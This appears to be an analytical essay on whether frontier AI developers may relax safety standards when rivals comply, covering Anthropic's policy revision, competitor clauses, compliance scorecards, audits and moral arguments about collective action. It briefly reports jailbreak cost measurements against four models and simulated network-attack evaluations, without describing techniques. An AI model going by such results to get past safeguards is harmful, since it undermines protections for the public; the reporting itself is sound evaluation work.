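Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its policy. First, it had hoped that clear capability thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the safeguards that the old policy implied for more advanced models might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND describes its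 highest security level as "currently not possible" and expects reaching it to require help from national security agencies.

These reasons apply more to some safeguards than to others. Anthropic reports that it adopted its existing protections against weapons misuse on its own and at reasonable cost. Its argument for a conditional policy applies to later, more expensive measures, and the new policy keeps the existing protections unconditional.

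Anthropic also set rules for cases where it continues because others are no safer. If it finds that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that it adds little risk itself, it must publish what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards and how that affected its decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve the report. These rules mostly make the decision more visible and harder for managers to make alone, whereas OpenAI's clause limits how far safeguards may fall.

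### Three promises about competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Version 3.4 took effect in July and was still current on 2 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page.

Two of the three commitments concern only "highly capable" models. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. A model also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. By November, Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). This activation alone does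 not establish that any of the three commitments has come into force.

The first commitment applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

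This limits the delay to roughly what one company can achieve. In the earlier pacing example, the leader was only a month ahead, which Anthropic would probably not call a significant lead. If the next developer were a year behind, pausing could gain almost a year, and the commitment would require Anthropic to use as much of that time as it needed.

The second commitment is the closest to a matching clause. It applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *all* competitors that have highly capable models, or are about to, can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic must then match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay its own highly capable models until it can.

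This commitment binds Anthropic only if every competitor close to building such models has strong safeguards. If there are five such competitors and four have excellent safeguards, a fifth with weak ones still releases Anthropic. A careless company that is years behind does not count unless it catches up.

Waiting for every other developer to comply makes sense for a weakest-link good, because that is when the last developer's compliance does the most good. It makes less sense for a standard that needs only four of six developers. If exactly three of Anthropic's five rivals complied, Anthropic would be the pivotal fourth participant, but this clause would not require it to comply.

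If every developer had only this clause, they could all wait for one another forever. The clause would require them to keep complying once they all did, but it would not require anyone to start. Anthropic's unconditional plans partly solve this problem because they require it to take some measures without waiting for others.

A single competitor can trigger the third commitment, which does not depend on highly capable models. Suppose a rival spends $10 million on a new system that catches far more attempts at misuse than Anthropic's does. Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it if doing so would cost $10 million or less, but the commitment does not apply if the same improvement would cost $30 million. Even when the commitment applies, Anthropic does not have to delay a model while it catches up.

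All three commitments leave a good deal to Anthropic's judgment. It warns that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies. Since the commitments require "clear" or "strong" evidence, Anthropic is usually free to proceed when in doubt. The scenarios also leave a large gap between them, which includes the situation that worries people most, a close race in which one leading rival is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix does not cover, but it has not promised to pause in those cases.

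### The dispute over the revision

Critics say the revision removed the one commitment that mattered. A promise to stop is easy to keep when rivals are equally careful or far behind. It matters most when a careless rival is close and stopping would be expensive, but Anthropic may now continue in that situation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), adds that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

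*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at Anthropic, argues that the old promise was not so firm. It says that Anthropic could always revise its policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post also concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not back out of. The warning therefore weakens the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but does not show that people were careless to rely on it.

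Anthropic mainly defends its change by arguing that if one company stops alone, the least careful developers may set the pace. Even if that is right, it supports a narrower change than the one Anthropic made. Anthropic could have kept its promise and added a clause releasing it in that situation, with conditions like OpenAI's. But a leading company might have to decide quickly and with poor information about its rivals. Some of the safeguards may also be out of reach for any company on its own, even when every competitor is careful, and a clause about competitors would not help with those.

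In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, cautiously sides with Anthropic on the revision of its policy. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But it fears that other companies will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and it expects the overall effect to depend on what they do and on how Anthropic applies the policy.

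That fear is reasonable given how the first policy spread. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. If companies tighten their policies partly because a rival's policy makes strict rules seem normal, they may loosen their own when a rival's looser policy does the same for lax ones. Google and OpenAI had already introduced competitor clauses in early 2025, though, before Anthropic did.

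Recent events complicate both sides' arguments. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). OpenAI said the same day that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, to its competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Leading companies can evidently hold back for a while without a binding agreement. But a pause in general release need not slow research inside the company, and a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it chooses.

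### Asking for what no company can create

Companies have asked for conditions that would make restraint easier for them, as in the Pacing the Frontier statement of July 2026. No single developer can pace the whole frontier, because it can slow its own work but cannot make its rivals slow down or give itself the power to inspect them.

Later proposals are more specific about what that might be. In September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements, shared protocols for reporting incidents, and a way to fit national and international standards together. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate at each limit before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor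 a model, but OpenAI has not said where the first limit lies or what evidence would be enough to pass.

Anthropic has made similar requests. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for legislation and steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. EconoTimes reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (*Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026).

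For now these are recommendations, and a company can sign one without changing what it does. They may still help in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. A rival can take a public request as a sign that the company would welcome joint restraint, but it is weak evidence because a company that intended to race would lose little by making the same request.

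### Testing the clauses on two cases

Suppose a company has six rivals, and all seven can build equally dangerous models. Five rivals comply with a strong standard. The sixth secures its model weights poorly and has released the model with few safeguards. The company wants to know whether it may stop complying too.

In the second case, all six rivals comply, including the sixth, which previously didn't, and nobody else offers an unguarded model. The company wants to leave because it thinks six are enough. The table shows how the competitor terms would apply if the company were each of the four developers in turn.

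| Company | Five of six rivals comply | All six rivals comply |
|---|---|---|
| Google | May count the sixth rival's model as a reason to accept weaker safeguards | Has no weaker rival to point to |
| OpenAI | May adjust its requirements if it meets the four conditions | Cannot use its escape clause |
| Meta | May find that its model no longer uniquely enables the harm | May have to stop, because people cannot get the same help elsewhere |
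| Anthropic | Has no duty to match all its competitors, but must try to adopt a better measure that it can afford | Must match its competitors or delay, if the models are highly capable |

In the first case, the company can't stop complying on the grounds that five rivals are careful. It could stop only because the sixth is careless, and its own compliance may still matter then. With the same risks as in the theft example, the chance of at least one theft is 63% if the company complies and 81% if it does not. Complying still lowers the risk by about 17 percentage points, yet Anthropic's duty to match its competitors would not apply.

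In the second case, none of the four clauses lets the company leave just because the others have done enough. That is right for security against theft, where leaving would raise the chance of a theft from 30% to 63%. But if a standard needed only four participants, the clauses would still keep the company in, even though leaving would do no immediate harm. The clauses depend on whether competitors are careful, not on whether another careful company is still needed.

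Suppose the company leaves such a standard anyway and releases an unguarded model. Six developers still comply, two more than necessary. But any of them with a clause like Anthropic's would no longer have a duty to match the rest, since one competitor is careless. Those with a clause like OpenAI's could consider an adjustment. If they decided one at a time and could see each other's choices, OpenAI's condition about overall risk would let two more leave but not a third.

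## How anyone can tell whether enough developers comply

A company can properly use an escape clause or a matching clause only if it knows what its rivals are doing. A company that wants to stop complying because enough others comply needs the same knowledge. The claim that enough others comply is a factual one, and whoever makes it has to say which developers count, what counts as complying, and who has checked.

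### Which developers count

The adoption share depends on which companies are counted, and the lists differ. Sixteen companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including some that largely don't develop models. Twenty had signed the Seoul commitments by December 2025. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies, which it chose mainly by how their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026.

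None of these lists includes Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best. Kimi qualifies, since Raschka put it about three months behind. Even if every company on a list refused to help criminals, a persistent criminal could still turn to a company that was left off.

A long list of compliant developers can also mislead. Suppose only four developers can build a dangerous model, and two of them comply. If twelve companies with harmless models also comply, the adoption share is 14 out of 16, or 88%, even though only half of the developers who can build a dangerous model comply.

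### From signing to protection

A developer can sign a standard without publishing a policy for meeting it, publish a policy without carrying it out, or carry it out without achieving the protection the standard was meant to provide. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but had published no framework by December 2025, according to METR. xAI published a framework that committed it to sharing evaluation results, but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

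A company may do everything in its policy and still fail to protect anyone. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make four leading models reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. All four developers are Seoul signatories with frameworks, so a count of signatures or policies would show full adoption even though only two of the models withstood the attacks. That gives little protection against criminals who try several models, because they can use the two that broke.

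### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the most detailed study of whether companies keep such promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for answers in what the sixteen companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored a point only if its own documents showed that it had done what it promised.

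Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Two researchers first scored every answer separately and agreed only 76% of the time, and then the whole team settled their disagreements. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements largely to the vague wording of the commitments. If careful readers of the same documents disagree on about a quarter of the answers, a company that wants to believe its rivals are careless, or that they are careful enough, can often find support for that belief.

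Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average score of 17%. The three criteria were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three, and eleven companies met none.

The eleven companies that scored zero may still have guarded their weights, because a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public proof. Some had few weights worth stealing, and others may have kept quiet about their security to avoid helping thieves. But a rival relying on public documents could not have known whether these companies were careful.

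Companies can also score highly without doing much. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them met the commitment by default because they made no models that generate either. All sixteen got credit for joining a forum for sharing information because they belonged to the same government-run consortium, though only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government access to non-public information about their models.

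Companies that signed earlier also complied more fully on average. The first seven averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Apple signed last, the following July. The early signatories may simply have been companies whose practices already fit the commitments. If so, the first companies to adopt a standard will tend to comply most fully, and the number of signatories will rise faster than compliance.

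### What twelve frameworks promise

A published framework gives outsiders more to check than a signature does. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve frameworks on METR's list against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible. Each was scored from 0 to 100%, with more credit for firm commitments than for phrases like "we may consider".

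Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The criteria are deliberately ambitious, so these scores partly reflect how young the field is. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, and that may be a fairer yardstick.

METR counts eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, but some of those conditions are weak. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on how clear and binding their commitments were. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI scored highest, at 50%, and the other eight got 25% or less. OpenAI commits to halting development at its critical thresholds but doesn't address withdrawing a model that is already in use. xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. METR's eight do not include xAI, so the two assessments differ on who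 has made the commitment as well as how firm it is.

Anthropic's score is for its policy before the February 2026 revision. Another reason for caution is that Stelling and colleagues, as they disclose, work for SaferAI, a non-profit that helped third-placed G42 write its framework.

These scores are also based on documents, so, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, a company with strong practices and a thin framework will score too low, and one that writes detailed promises and breaks them will score too high. They gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The Future of Life Institute, which also considers testing, research and the harm that products have done, rated Google DeepMind well above Meta.

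### Newer scorecards

The Future of Life Institute graded AI companies in its July 2026 index, using seven expert reviewers and 37 indicators. No company scored above a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said the testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use.

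The institute could not check individual companies' claims, so it had to assume their official reports were true. It left out spending on protecting model weights because companies rarely disclose it. Three years after the first White House commitments, outsiders still knew very little about how well companies protect model weights, the safety measure everyone depends on most.

Testing models directly reduces this reliance on what companies say. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes a test of whether common tricks can get past those refusals. But such an index doesn't measure whether someone could steal the model, and it doesn't cover more capable models that the company hasn't released.

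### Why similar policies may not be comparable

Each company chooses its own thresholds, so even perfect compliance with every framework would not mean equal protection. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the levels of hacking ability at which three companies' policies require stronger safeguards.

| Company and policy | Threshold for hacking ability | What it depends on |
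|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | – |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "High" | The model makes attacks easier to scale up, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | What the model can do |
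| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025), "Critical" | The model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | What the model can do |

Google's threshold and OpenAI's "High" describe roughly the same danger, but a model could cross one and not the other. Anterola and colleagues translate both into expected harm. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × damage per success

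Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $5 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the expected harm rises to $180 million, so the model adds $80 million. If the company limits the model to vetted customers, and this cuts the added harm to a tenth, the model adds $8 million. OpenAI's threshold gives the same result in both cases, because the model's abilities are the same. Google's might apply only to the first, but outsiders can't tell, because Google doesn't define "severe".

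Anterola and colleagues show the practical effect with two models from April 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed every step in two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in six. OpenAI classified its model as "High" and added safeguards, including a programme to restrict some access to trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking, so its more capable model triggered nothing. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, and released a safeguarded successor to the public in June. Someone who judged compliance only by written thresholds would have missed these precautions.

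### A common floor

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, which is a minimum threshold for every company and a shared procedure for measuring whether a model has crossed it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds. For hacking, the minimum threshold would be the ability to complete the 32-step attack at all. Testers would use the same software, allow each model the same 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) and fix the number of attempts in advance. Both April models would have crossed this threshold.

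The testing procedure matters as much as the threshold. Models complete more of the attack when they can use more tokens, so a company could keep a model below the threshold by limiting its tokens during the test. It could also run fewer attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all of ten attempts, but an 8% chance of failing all of fifty.

Anterola and colleagues would count the threshold as crossed only if the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate is above zero, a rule meant to prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result. But with the statistical method they choose, one success always puts the lower end above zero. Requiring two or three successes would come closer to what they want, though it would also miss more models that rarely succeed.

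A common floor is harder to set for other dangers. The three companies describe their lower thresholds for biological weapons in similar words, but Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to express them as a number. Anthropic has said it is hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's lower threshold. For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring whether AI progress has sped up well beyond its earlier trend.

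They describe the minimum standard for hacking as "verifiable now but not yet enforceable". No public body can make every company meet it. California's law, for instance, penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, but not for falling below a shared minimum.

### What auditors can establish

Outsiders can run a simulated attack on any model they can use. But they need confidential records to find out how often a company's vetting lets criminals through or how many employees can copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend audits in which independent experts get secure access to such records, interview staff, and check the company's claims and practices against relevant standards.

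An auditor could, for example, check whether restricting access to a model keeps criminals from using it. Anterola and colleagues estimate that a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion a year in expected harm only if restrictions cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have with a public release. Most of the inputs are assumptions, so the figure is only illustrative. But an auditor with the company's records could compare its performance with a target like this, which someone who has only its framework cannot do.

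How much an audit proves depends on how much the auditor has to take on trust. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach only the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and assess the whole company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception. Today's audits can catch mistakes and some false claims, but they can't rule out the kind of secret model that Fudenberg and Koh worry about.

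Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a company's models or the software around them can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Companies revise their safety policies too. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. An audit from January would have checked Anthropic against promises that it replaced in February.

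Google DeepMind and OpenAI paid their outside testers, which the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw as a limit on the testers' independence. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose such ties and would bar companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor.

### Twelve signatures

Suppose twelve firms sign a standard that works if at least ten comply, and each truly complies with probability 0.7. This probability is invented, and the scores above can't supply a real one, since a company that meets 70% of a list of criteria is not the same as a company that has a 70% chance of complying. If each firm's compliance is independent of the others', the chance that ten, eleven or twelve comply is:

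66 × 0.7¹⁰ × 0.3² + 12 × 0.7¹¹ × 0.3 + 0.7¹² ≈ 0.168 + 0.071 + 0.014 ≈ 0.25

A manager at one of these firms who counts signatures will find two more than the standard needs to work. But the chance that the standard is working is only 25%, and the chance that at least ten of the other eleven firms comply is 11%.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because companies copy one another and face the same laws and customers. When firms' decisions are correlated, a high threshold is more likely to be met and a low one less likely. Suppose the twelve firms are equally likely to all be in a careful period, when each complies with probability 0.9, or a careless one, when each complies with probability 0.5. The average is still 0.7, but the chance that at least ten comply rises to 45%, while the chance that at least seven comply falls from 88% to 69%.

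Audits can greatly improve these odds. Suppose an audit always passes a firm that complies and catches 80% of those that don't. A firm that passes then complies with probability 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.92. If all twelve firms pass, and both compliance and audit errors are independent from firm to firm, the chance that at least ten comply is 94%. But the chance that all twelve comply, which is what matters for guarding model weights, is still only 37%.

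## Whether one more complier still makes a difference

Suppose auditors have confirmed that six developers all follow a standard that protects the public as long as at least four of them do. Complying costs each developer $15 million a year more than it saves, and the managers of one developer would like to stop. They could argue:

1. Enough developers comply to provide the protection.
2. Enough will still comply if we stop.
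3. Complying is costly.
4. Nobody has to do something costly that changes nothing.
5. So we may stop.

This argument for letting a developer stop complying doesn't work for a standard without a protection threshold, such as one for guarding model weights, because every developer that leaves raises the risk. Even when a standard has a threshold, managers rarely have good evidence of how many rivals comply. The argument is still worth testing on a case where managers have that evidence.

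The claim that nobody has to make a useless sacrifice is plausible. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a hundred miners trapped by rising water. Four people can save them all by standing on a platform that raises a lift. A fifth person could join them, or go elsewhere and save ten other people. If the fifth person joins, the ten die and no additional miners are saved. Crediting each of the five with a fifth of the rescue, or 20 lives, would wrongly make joining seem better than saving the ten. Parfit concludes that someone who believes a group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it.

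The managers have a weaker case for not complying than the fifth rescuer has for leaving. The rescuer can see four other people on the platform, and the rescue is soon over, while a safety standard may have to work for years. The rescuer also leaves to save ten lives. The managers would have a similar case if they spent the $15 million on a more useful safety measure. If they kept it as profit, even a small chance that the public will need their compliance could matter more than the money.

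### What a small chance is worth

Managers can be almost sure that a standard will hold without them and still have a strong reason to keep complying. Parfit argues that it may be irrational to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but that nuclear engineers should consider the same chance of killing a million. Small chances also add up. If each of a reactor's many components had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, and there were many reactors, a catastrophe would happen fairly soon.

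To take small chances into account, a developer can multiply the chance that its choice decides the outcome by what everyone would lose if the protection failed. It has a reason to comply if:

chance of being pivotal × collective loss > cost

If the chance is 2% and the cost is 1, the collective loss has to exceed 50.

In the earlier example, where rivals complied with probability 0.95 and the chance of being pivotal was about 2%, complying was worth only $1.3 million to the developer because it counted only its own losses. A moral calculation also includes the public's losses. Complying is worth $15 million a year if losing the protection would cause more than about $700 million a year in expected harm, which is the harm from adding 0.07 percentage points to the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. A developer that is confident its rivals will comply may therefore have no selfish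 reason to comply but still have a moral one.

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) applies the same reasoning to buying factory-farmed chicken. Suppose a butcher orders 25 more chickens each time 25 are sold. Most purchases make no difference, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 more. On average, then, each purchase leads to one more chicken being ordered.

Kagan accepts that this depends on what the shopper knows. A shopper who knew that exactly 66 other people would buy a chicken that day would do no harm by buying one, because the butcher would order two more crates either way. A manager who was certain that five rivals would comply all year, whatever the manager's own company did, would be in the same position. The argument for release would then survive this objection, but no audit can make a manager certain of what rivals will do.

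### When there is a large buffer

People often know roughly how far they are from a threshold. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson 2018), a man called Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. He would print 25,000 the next month if he ever sold more than 18,000. Sales are very unlikely to land exactly on that tipping point, so each purchase leads on average to almost no extra T-shirts, rather than the roughly one that Kagan's reasoning implies. Budolfson argues that the distance from the tipping point usually matters much more than the number of people involved. Even a modest buffer can make one person's choice practically irrelevant, if the buffer is reliable.

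A larger industry could have a buffer like this. Suppose there are twelve developers, each complies with probability 0.95, and the standard still needs only four of them. The chance that exactly three of the other eleven comply is about one in 180 million. Spending $15 million on compliance would be justified only if the collective loss exceeded $2.7 quadrillion a year, more than twenty times the world's annual output. Budolfson's objection clearly succeeds here, and on this calculation alone the developer may stop complying.

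The chance is that tiny only if the buffer is as reliable as it looks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the auditors have made a serious mistake or that a price war is about to begin, and that in either case each developer would have only a 50% chance of complying. The chance that exactly three of the other eleven comply would then be 8%. The overall chance of being pivotal is 1% of 8%, or about one in 1,240, and a collective loss of $19 billion a year would be enough to justify complying. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that the managers have misjudged their rivals. Before relying on a buffer, they should ask what could make several developers stop complying at once.

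With six developers, the buffer is only two companies. Budolfson's examples, such as elections and national food markets, involve far more people, so his objection applies less strongly to a frontier developer than to a shopper.

### Helping without making a difference

Parfit, Kagan and Budolfson disagree about how often small chances matter, but all these calculations measure an act by the difference it might make. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) proposes asking instead whether the act helps to bring about an outcome, and thinks it can help without making a difference to whether the outcome happens. Nefsky agrees with the many voters in large elections who believe that their vote helps their candidate, though they don't expect it to decide the result.

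Asker (2023) argues in *The problem of collective impact* that an act can help bring about an outcome if the outcome might still fail to happen partly because too few people act, and might still happen partly because enough do. If passengers are bailing out a ship with buckets, and it might sink because too few of them are bailing, each passenger can help, even if no single bucketful decides whether it sinks. But if the ship has infallible pumps that will start just in time, the passengers' work is superfluous, even if they finish before the pumps are needed.

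If Nefsky is right, a developer has a reason to comply whenever the protection could still fail because too few others comply. The developer doesn't need to show that its own exit might be decisive. But the reason disappears once something else guarantees the protection.

The strength of the reason is less clear. Nefsky wants it to outweigh minor conveniences and to apply across the whole range of such cases, but Asker argues that Nefsky's account cannot achieve both. A reason that can hardly outweigh a minor convenience would not be enough on its own to make a developer spend $15 million a year.

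Nefsky also thinks the resulting duty is "imperfect", meaning that people must do their part enough of the time but not every time. Someone who usually avoids driving may have done enough about climate change, even if they drive one Sunday. This doesn't fit safety standards well, because a developer that tests three of its four new models has not done enough if the fourth is dangerous.

### Protection that lasts and protection that lapses

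A developer that calls the protection "secured" may mean only that enough others comply today, or may mean that enough would keep complying if this developer left. In the strongest sense, "secured" means the protection would last even if everyone stopped complying.

Smallpox vaccination came close to this. Once nobody had the disease, there was nobody to catch it from, and countries could stop routine vaccination. Someone could still release stored virus deliberately, but protection no longer depends on parents vaccinating their children.

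Protection against measles depends on continued vaccination, because children are born without lasting immunity. Suppose 97% of a country's people are immune and newborns replace 1% of the population each year. If vaccination stopped, immunity would fall below the 93% threshold in about four years, even if no one lost their immunity.

On 17 November 2026, PAHO (2026), the international health agency for the Americas, announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. The same strain had circulated continuously in each country for at least 12 months, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026). The United States had held the status for 26 years. According to Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026), vaccination coverage among its kindergarteners had fallen to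 92.4%. PAHO calls for at least 95% in every community.

Inquisitr's *PAHO strips US, Mexico and Bolivia of measles elimination status* (2026) quotes PAHO's director, Jarbas Barbosa, as saying that measles elimination is "not a trophy that is won once and placed on a ...". The region as a whole had already lost its status twice. It regained the status in 2024, after Venezuela and Brazil stopped their outbreaks, and lost it again a year later because of an outbreak in Canada. Canada has since stopped that outbreak, according to Barbosa's remarks in 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026). Countries can evidently rebuild this protection, but people fall ill in the meantime.

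AI standards mostly resemble measles vaccination. Each new model is like a newborn child, because the tests and safeguards that a developer applied to its last model don't cover the next one. New companies also change the share of developers who comply. Suppose a standard works if at least two-thirds of the relevant developers comply, and five out of six do. If one stops complying, four out of six remain, which is just enough. A year later, a seventh company catches up and doesn't comply, so the share falls to four out of seven and the protection fails. If the developer that stopped had kept complying, the share would have been five out of seven, which is enough. Its exit did no harm at first but caused the protection to fail a year later, even though the other five original developers hadn't changed what they were doing.

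Some safety work does last. Suppose developers delay a model that is very good at hacking while software companies repair the flaws it has found. Those repairs remain after the delay ends, so releasing the model then does not undo them. But a more capable model may find new flaws, and developers would need another delay while those are repaired.

A lapse in compliance may also be harder to reverse than a lapse in measles vaccination if a company publishes the weights of a dangerous model before compliance recovers.

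### When every developer makes the same argument

When all six developers comply, each can truthfully say that enough would remain if it alone left, but if all six leave for that reason, none will remain. The fact that any one of them may leave doesn't mean that they all may, because at most two can leave together, and the argument gives no basis for choosing which two.

People can avoid the objection "What if everyone did that?" by describing their choice more precisely. *The moral obligation to be vaccinated* (Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu, 2018) gives the example of someone who refuses a vaccine because they know that 95% of other people will have it. If everyone refused vaccination, the result would be terrible. But if people refused only when they knew that enough others were vaccinated, refusals would stop before they did any damage. Parfit similarly observes that a person can consistently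 want everyone to withhold contributions they know would make no difference.

This defence works for the six developers if they decide one at a time and can see who has already left. After the first two leave, the other four know that the protection depends on all of them staying. If the developers decide at the same time, each has to guess what the others will do. If each leaves with a probability of one-third, two will leave on average, but more than two will leave 32% of the time, and the protection will then fail. To keep that risk below 1%, each developer would have to limit its chance of leaving to about 8%.

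Developers may effectively decide at the same time even if they stop complying months apart, because they are slow to learn what their rivals are doing. If a yearly audit shows that all six comply, any of them might still rely on it long after two others have stopped.

Developers also can't always excuse themselves afterwards by saying that they made no difference. Suppose four of the six leave at once. Each can point out that if it had stayed, only three would have complied, which is still too few. Parfit considers two people who shoot a man at the same moment, where either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shot makes a difference given the other, but both people act wrongly because together they kill him. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. By this principle, the four developers are responsible for the failure,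 at least if they could have foreseen that others would leave too.

A developer has a better case for leaving if it differs from the others in a relevant way. In the earlier example of a one-year pause, the two developers furthest behind could both leave safely, but the leader couldn't use the same argument. But when the developers are interchangeable, they need some way to decide who leaves, and the argument for leaving doesn't provide one.

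### Extra developers as a safety margin

Two of the six developers are surplus only if the other four never fail to comply. A company that means to comply may be careless, run out of money or get a new owner with different priorities. The table shows how often fewer than four developers would comply in a given year if each one that tried had an independent 95% chance of success.

| Developers trying to comply | Chance that fewer than four succeed |
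|---|---|
| 4 | 18.5% |
| 5 | 2.3% |
| 6 | 0.2% |
| 7 | 0.02% |

With exactly four developers complying, the standard would fail about once every five years. A fifth reduces the risk by 16 percentage points, and a sixth reduces it by another two. If the public should face no more than a 1% chance of failure, the standard needs all six.

People disagree about vaccination in a similar way. Giubilini explains that some object to mandatory vaccination above the herd immunity threshold because it exposes people to the small risks of a vaccine for no benefit. He replies that vaccination rates often fall back below the threshold, and suggests that it may be better to err on the side of safety.

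The need for some margin doesn't justify adding compliers indefinitely. With seven developers, each has only a 0.2% chance of being pivotal. Spending $15 million a year on the seventh is worthwhile only if losing the protection would cause at least $7 billion a year in expected harm. It might well be worthwhile for a standard against engineered pandemics, but probably not for one against minor fraud.

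Some extra compliance may also be hard to replace quickly. If a developer dismisses its security staff and needs a year to rebuild the team, it can't step in when another company fails. Keeping staff and systems ready gives the public some of the benefit of a margin, even if the developer no longer applies the standard to every model.

### Exits that lead to other exits

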